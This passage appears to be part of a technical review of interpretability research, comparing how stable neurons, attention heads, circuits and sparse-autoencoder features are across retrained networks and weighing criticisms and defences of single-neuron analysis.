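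Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested the clock–pizza distinction on hundreds of trained networks. They grouped the neurons in each network by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Networks of the design associated with the clock had the same disc-shaped representation as the pizza networks. A test could detect a small difference in how the two designs' neurons behaved, but the designs were closer to each other than to any other in the study. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. The paper shows that the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

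Whether a network stays the same after retraining depends on how abstractly one describes it. The circle recurs in so many studies that *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity, but the frequencies change from run to run. Although a broad enough description will fit almost any set of networks, the circular description also predicts how many frequencies they need. It is less clear how much of this applies to language models, whose tasks lack such a tidy mathematical structure.

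### Attention heads and the residual stream

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied retraining in small language models on an unusually large scale. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 designs with two to eight layers, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 Small.

They compared attention heads by their attention patterns, which show how much each token attends to each earlier one. These patterns are defined over tokens, so they can be compared across seeds without aligning coordinates. For each head, they searched the same layer of every other copy for the head with the highest cosine similarity, averaged over 100 prompts, and then averaged these best scores across the copies.

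Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly.

A score of 0.70 indicates less similarity than it seems to, because attention values are never negative and so even unrelated heads have a positive cosine. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The measure itself may cause part of this drop, because the first token can attend only to itself, and this fixed entry counts for more in a short prompt.

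Training with AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in models without MLP blocks, and it hardly changed prediction quality. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights) separately from the gradient step. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability, since layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.51 in one version of GPT-2 Small and −0.82 in the other. The correlation of exactly −1 in most of the two-layer models is little evidence of a relationship, because any two points lie on a straight line.

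Removing an unstable head tended to do more damage, relative to removing its neighbours, in later layers than in early ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, some of the most important heads are among the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads in every comparison, but the team measured the stream with CKA and the heads by best-match cosine, and the two scales aren't equivalent. CKA also stays the same when the stream is rotated, whereas the cosine score compares each head with a single counterpart. The result fits the idea that separately trained models build similar overall representations from different parts, but it doesn't show how large the difference in stability is.

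### From most to least stable

The table orders the statistics by how well they survive retraining. The results come from different networks and are measured on different scales, so the order is partly a matter of judgement for neighbouring rows in the middle and more certain at the top and bottom.

| Statistic | Evidence from retraining |
|---|---|
| Which layer corresponds to which | CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time in ten small image classifiers |
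| Shares of common kinds of neuron at each depth | Nearly the same curves in five GPT-2 Medium models |
| Number of concept detectors | Similar in retrained AlexNets, but sensitive to the training method |
| Distances between category averages | 88% shared variance in the final layer of an image classifier |
| Distances between single inputs | Shared variance as low as 44%, 62% and 71% in three image-classifier designs |
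| Attention patterns of single heads | Best-match cosine of about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in a middle layer of an eight-layer model |
| Close counterparts for single neurons | 1–5% of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models |
| Exact frequencies in modular addition | Fewer than one in five shared on average, by the symmetry argument for $n = 59$ |
| The role of the neuron at a given index | No better than chance |

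## Criticisms of single-neuron analysis and the replies

Critics of studying neurons one at a time point to their low recurrence across seeds. They also argue that the evidence behind neuron labels is too informal, that neurons respond to unrelated things, and that learned features would be better units. Several teams published replies in 2026, but most address how readable neurons are within one model, not whether their labels survive retraining.

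### Few neurons recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in models trained from other seeds, and concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. If a neuron is largely an accident of one training run, findings about it won't generalize to other networks.

The importance of getting the same neurons from different seeds depends on what the labels are for. An auditor advising a company on whether to release a particular chatbot needs labels that are accurate for that chatbot's weights, whether or not another seed would have produced the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap's audits of fine-tuned models are an example. A scientist who wants to know what language models in general learn, however, needs findings that recur.

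Reappearing after retraining is also a poor test of whether a neuron's label is right. Small networks that learn modular addition use different frequencies after retraining, yet researchers can work out what the neurons compute in each network.

The auditor's reply has the drawback that someone has to label each new model from scratch, though this is more practical now that AI agents can write the descriptions. It also makes it more important that a label holds for the same network on other texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the essays from Goodfire, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Neuron labels can change with the dataset, so they might be least reliable in those untested situations, where an auditor needs them most.

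### Intuition and chosen examples

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. People who see a striking picture of what activates a neuron easily assume, without checking, that the picture is typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, and that it is representative of the network's other neurons.

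The first assumption can fail. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Huszár about a neuron that responds to random noise. A method that computes the "ideal" input for this neuron might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise. The second assumption can fail too. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive, but when Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

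Leavitt and Morcos recommend replacing vague claims with ones that an experiment could refute, and show how to improve a claim step by step:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work" is too vague to be false.
2. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, since it doesn't say how many such neurons to expect by chance, and they could exist without mattering.
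3. "If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy" makes a causal prediction.
4. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also states a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. In that case, removing a direction that represents curves across several neurons should do more damage than removing single neurons.

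The fourth version compares neurons with other directions, as the rotation tests do, but it measures damage to the network instead of how easy the directions are to label.

Ablation can't settle everything, though. A network trained with a neuron in place may depend on it even if the network could have learned to do without it. To find out whether networks need selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. According to the account from Meta AI (2020), they added a term for class selectivity to the loss of image classifiers. In outline, the new loss is

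$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda S$$

where $S$ measures how selective the neurons are. A positive $\lambda$ discourages selectivity and a negative one encourages it.

Reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity made the networks significantly worse. The less selective networks also coped better with blur and noise, but were more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them. The researchers compare selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to speed but doesn't propel the car. If a network can recognise cats without cat neurons, they say, we shouldn't try to understand networks by studying cat neurons.

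I think this conclusion goes too far. The experiments show that a network can work without selective neurons, but they don't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit from an ordinary AlexNet, accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points. Class selectivity also covers only the categories the network has to tell apart. A neuron that responds to fur would have a clear label but could have low class selectivity, because many animals have fur.

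The results limit what one can conclude from counting selective neurons. Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different numbers of them, so the count depends on how developers trained the network as well as on what the task requires. A developer could deliberately reduce selectivity with little loss of accuracy, which would make the network harder to audit by this method.

Researchers have taken up the more general complaint about evidence. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. The 2026 defences of neurons mostly rely on removing neurons or predicting their activations, tests that a label can fail.

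### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers most often move away from analyzing single neurons because of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, because superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. A network with no more features than neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if it represents those features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

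Researchers also disagree about what having a single meaning involves. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It has a single causal role in the model.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, so it fails the first criterion but arguably meets the fourth. The 2026 replies use different criteria, so they don't all answer the same objection.

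**A few neurons can control a behaviour.** Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by comparing the sentence with a version whose subject had the other number:

$$\text{score} = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

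Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the original and altered sentences, and $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. If the neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each extra unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.2, the score is 0.4. The team computed the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations, a method called RelP. It then kept the highest-scoring neurons, fixed the others at their average activations, and tested the original model on new sentences:

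$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{selected neurons only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A score of 1 means that the selected neurons alone perform the task as well as the full network. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing only the selected neurons at their averages. A result near 0 means that the other neurons can't perform the task without them.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A model may contain several sets of neurons that can each do the same job, as Eswar and colleagues found for refusals. Passing the reverse test makes that less likely here.

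The neuron circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had found neurons much worse because they had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which belong to the residual stream, instead of the activations inside the block. Only the inner activations have the special axes that the nonlinearity creates. Using the inner activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and the better scoring method closed the remaining gap.

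In a second task, the model had to identify the state a city is in and then name that state's capital. The team found small groups of neurons linked to single steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by steering them.

These results show that neurons can be good units for explaining a behaviour, but they don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" might do something unrelated in other texts, and this test wouldn't reveal it.

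**Most neurons may have one main job.** Cammarata's essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to fire on related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", later fired on "diy" as well, and eventually fired on "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common. Poor tools can also make a neuron's inputs look unrelated. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to fire on unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it covered only earlier text.

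The essay also disputes the best-known evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image network in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published example.

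The percentages are rough, since Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis. They also depend on counting offshoots as part of one job. That seems reasonable for understanding why a neuron fires on particular inputs. But predicting when the "iy" neuron will fire requires knowing that it also fires on "do it yourself", so a label that gives only the main job would be incomplete.

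**Descriptions can predict what neurons do.** Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them.

The team first found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect comes from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The team then traced how other parts of the network drive each neuron and use its output, and grouped the neuron's activity into "modes" with different functions. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team says some are genuinely polysemantic.

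The 95% accuracy at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text came from one test of the descriptions. In another, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo at best. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

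These scores show that the descriptions are informative, but not that neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Annotators once found patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its coordinates. A comparison with random directions is therefore essential, and Tigges and colleagues include such baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute.

**A neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once.** Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, it can fire on many unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect, as the "John" neuron does. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

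Because the 99% figure describes what a neuron contributes "at once", it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. A neuron could contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. The figure also doesn't show that 99% of labels based on top-activating texts are right. The label that failed to mention "John" was based on such texts.

Shone and Dunlap reply to two other objections. One is that models represent concepts differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons at different depths. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this is true, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts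 related to the fact, so the fact was still readable.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The table shows four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

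| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. The number needed also rose between two mixture-of-experts Granite models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

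These numbers are far larger than the 200 or so neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits, but those circuits covered one narrow behaviour, the choice between "is" and "are", whereas inneratom-ai required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The results can both be right, and they suggest that a small set of neurons may explain one behaviour, while explaining everything a large model does on a single token would involve hundreds of thousands.

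In the study, inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left one group of neurons, the shared expert, untouched. When inneratom-ai also counted that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. When it ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, the figure was 12%.

Neurons in experts may also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

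None of this shows that the labels are wrong. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear and accurate description, the explanation of one token would still be too long for a person to read. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### Readable neurons are not necessarily stable ones

None of the four 2026 defences seems to match neurons between networks trained from different seeds. Arora and colleagues used the public Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, Tigges and colleagues used one Qwen model, and Shone and Dunlap also used existing models.

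Cammarata did train new networks, but for another purpose. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original InceptionV1, an image classifier, were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. This suggests that the *share* of readable neurons can persist through retraining, at least for one kind of image network.

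The same experiment suggests that labels can change with network size. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions several neurons shared this role, each responding to specific cars. "Car" could therefore be an excellent label for a neuron in the small network but match no single neuron in the large one.

High readability (90%) and low recurrence (1–5%) are therefore compatible. If 90% of neuron poles in each of two networks have one main job, the two sets of jobs could be the same, partly the same or completely different, so neither figure can replace the other.

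But better descriptions would make stability easier to measure. In the earlier example comparing a base model with its chat version, two labels for an unchanged neuron agreed 60% of the time, and the margin of error was about 8 percentage points. If they agreed 95% of the time, the margin would be about 4 points. The same applies to matched neurons in retrained networks, so the new labelling methods could help test whether labels are stable, which their developers haven't yet done.

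### Replacing neurons with learned features

Some critics would replace neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. A common type of SAE rewrites a vector $x$ of activations as

$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d$$

The encoder $E$ computes a value for each feature, TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $D$ adds up one direction for each remaining feature. An SAE usually has many more features than $x$ has coordinates, so it could separate things that share a neuron.

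But an SAE is itself a network trained from random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's seed. The order of SAE features is arbitrary, like that of hidden neurons, so they matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

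SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 86.5% accurate at predicting where it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. So a feature can have a clear label and still not recur, which is also true of neurons. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model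 uses.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They studied models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. The table shows how many features matched between two SAEs trained from different seeds on one of these models.

| Features in each SAE | Matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
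| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls as the SAEs grow, but their number rises. The largest SAE also kept 64 features active at a time, while the other two kept 32. Paulo and Belrose found that keeping more features active lowers the overlap, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Peng and colleagues think that the models do have a fixed set of basic, or "atomic", features, and that a larger SAE finds more of them, starting with the most common. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atomic feature $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ the sum of these probabilities for all features rarer than the $m$ most common. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a well-trained SAE with $m$ features will recover feature $i$ if

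$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Common features should therefore appear in every SAE. The theorem gives no such guarantee for rare ones, so they may differ from one SAE to the next.

Several of their results fit this theory. In SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, and at larger sizes the more common features were clearly more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. Principal components, which Dey and colleagues prefer to neurons, overlapped much less across collections, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. However, the theory assumes that each vector is a sum of a few features, and the team tested it on finished text vectors, not on the MLP layers of a language model.

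Match rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the matching standard, the training time and the initial weights. Peng and colleagues used only the decoder directions, so their standard is easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as matched if its closest neighbour in the other SAE has a cosine above 0.9. By that measure, the overlap between seeds rose throughout training and reached 19.8% after about 200 million activation vectors, so a low match rate can mean that the SAEs haven't trained for long enough. In a pair of SAEs with the same initial weights but different data orders, the overlap instead fell over training, to 30.0%, so a higher match rate can come from a shared starting point.

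The 30% for SAE features in Llama 3 8B and the 1–5% for neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia also come from different kinds of experiment, so they don't show that features are more stable than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues retrained the whole language model, while Paulo and Belrose retrained only the SAE, which left every neuron in the language model unchanged. If someone retrained the language model and then trained a new SAE on it, either step could change the features.

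For an audit of one fixed model, neurons have two advantages over the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They don't depend on the seed of a second network, and they don't leave out part of the layer's activity, as an SAE does when it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. But an SAE may find a concept that is spread over many neurons and that no neuron label would describe. An auditor who relies on such a feature can train a second SAE from a new seed and check whether the feature appears again, which takes far less compute than retraining the language model.
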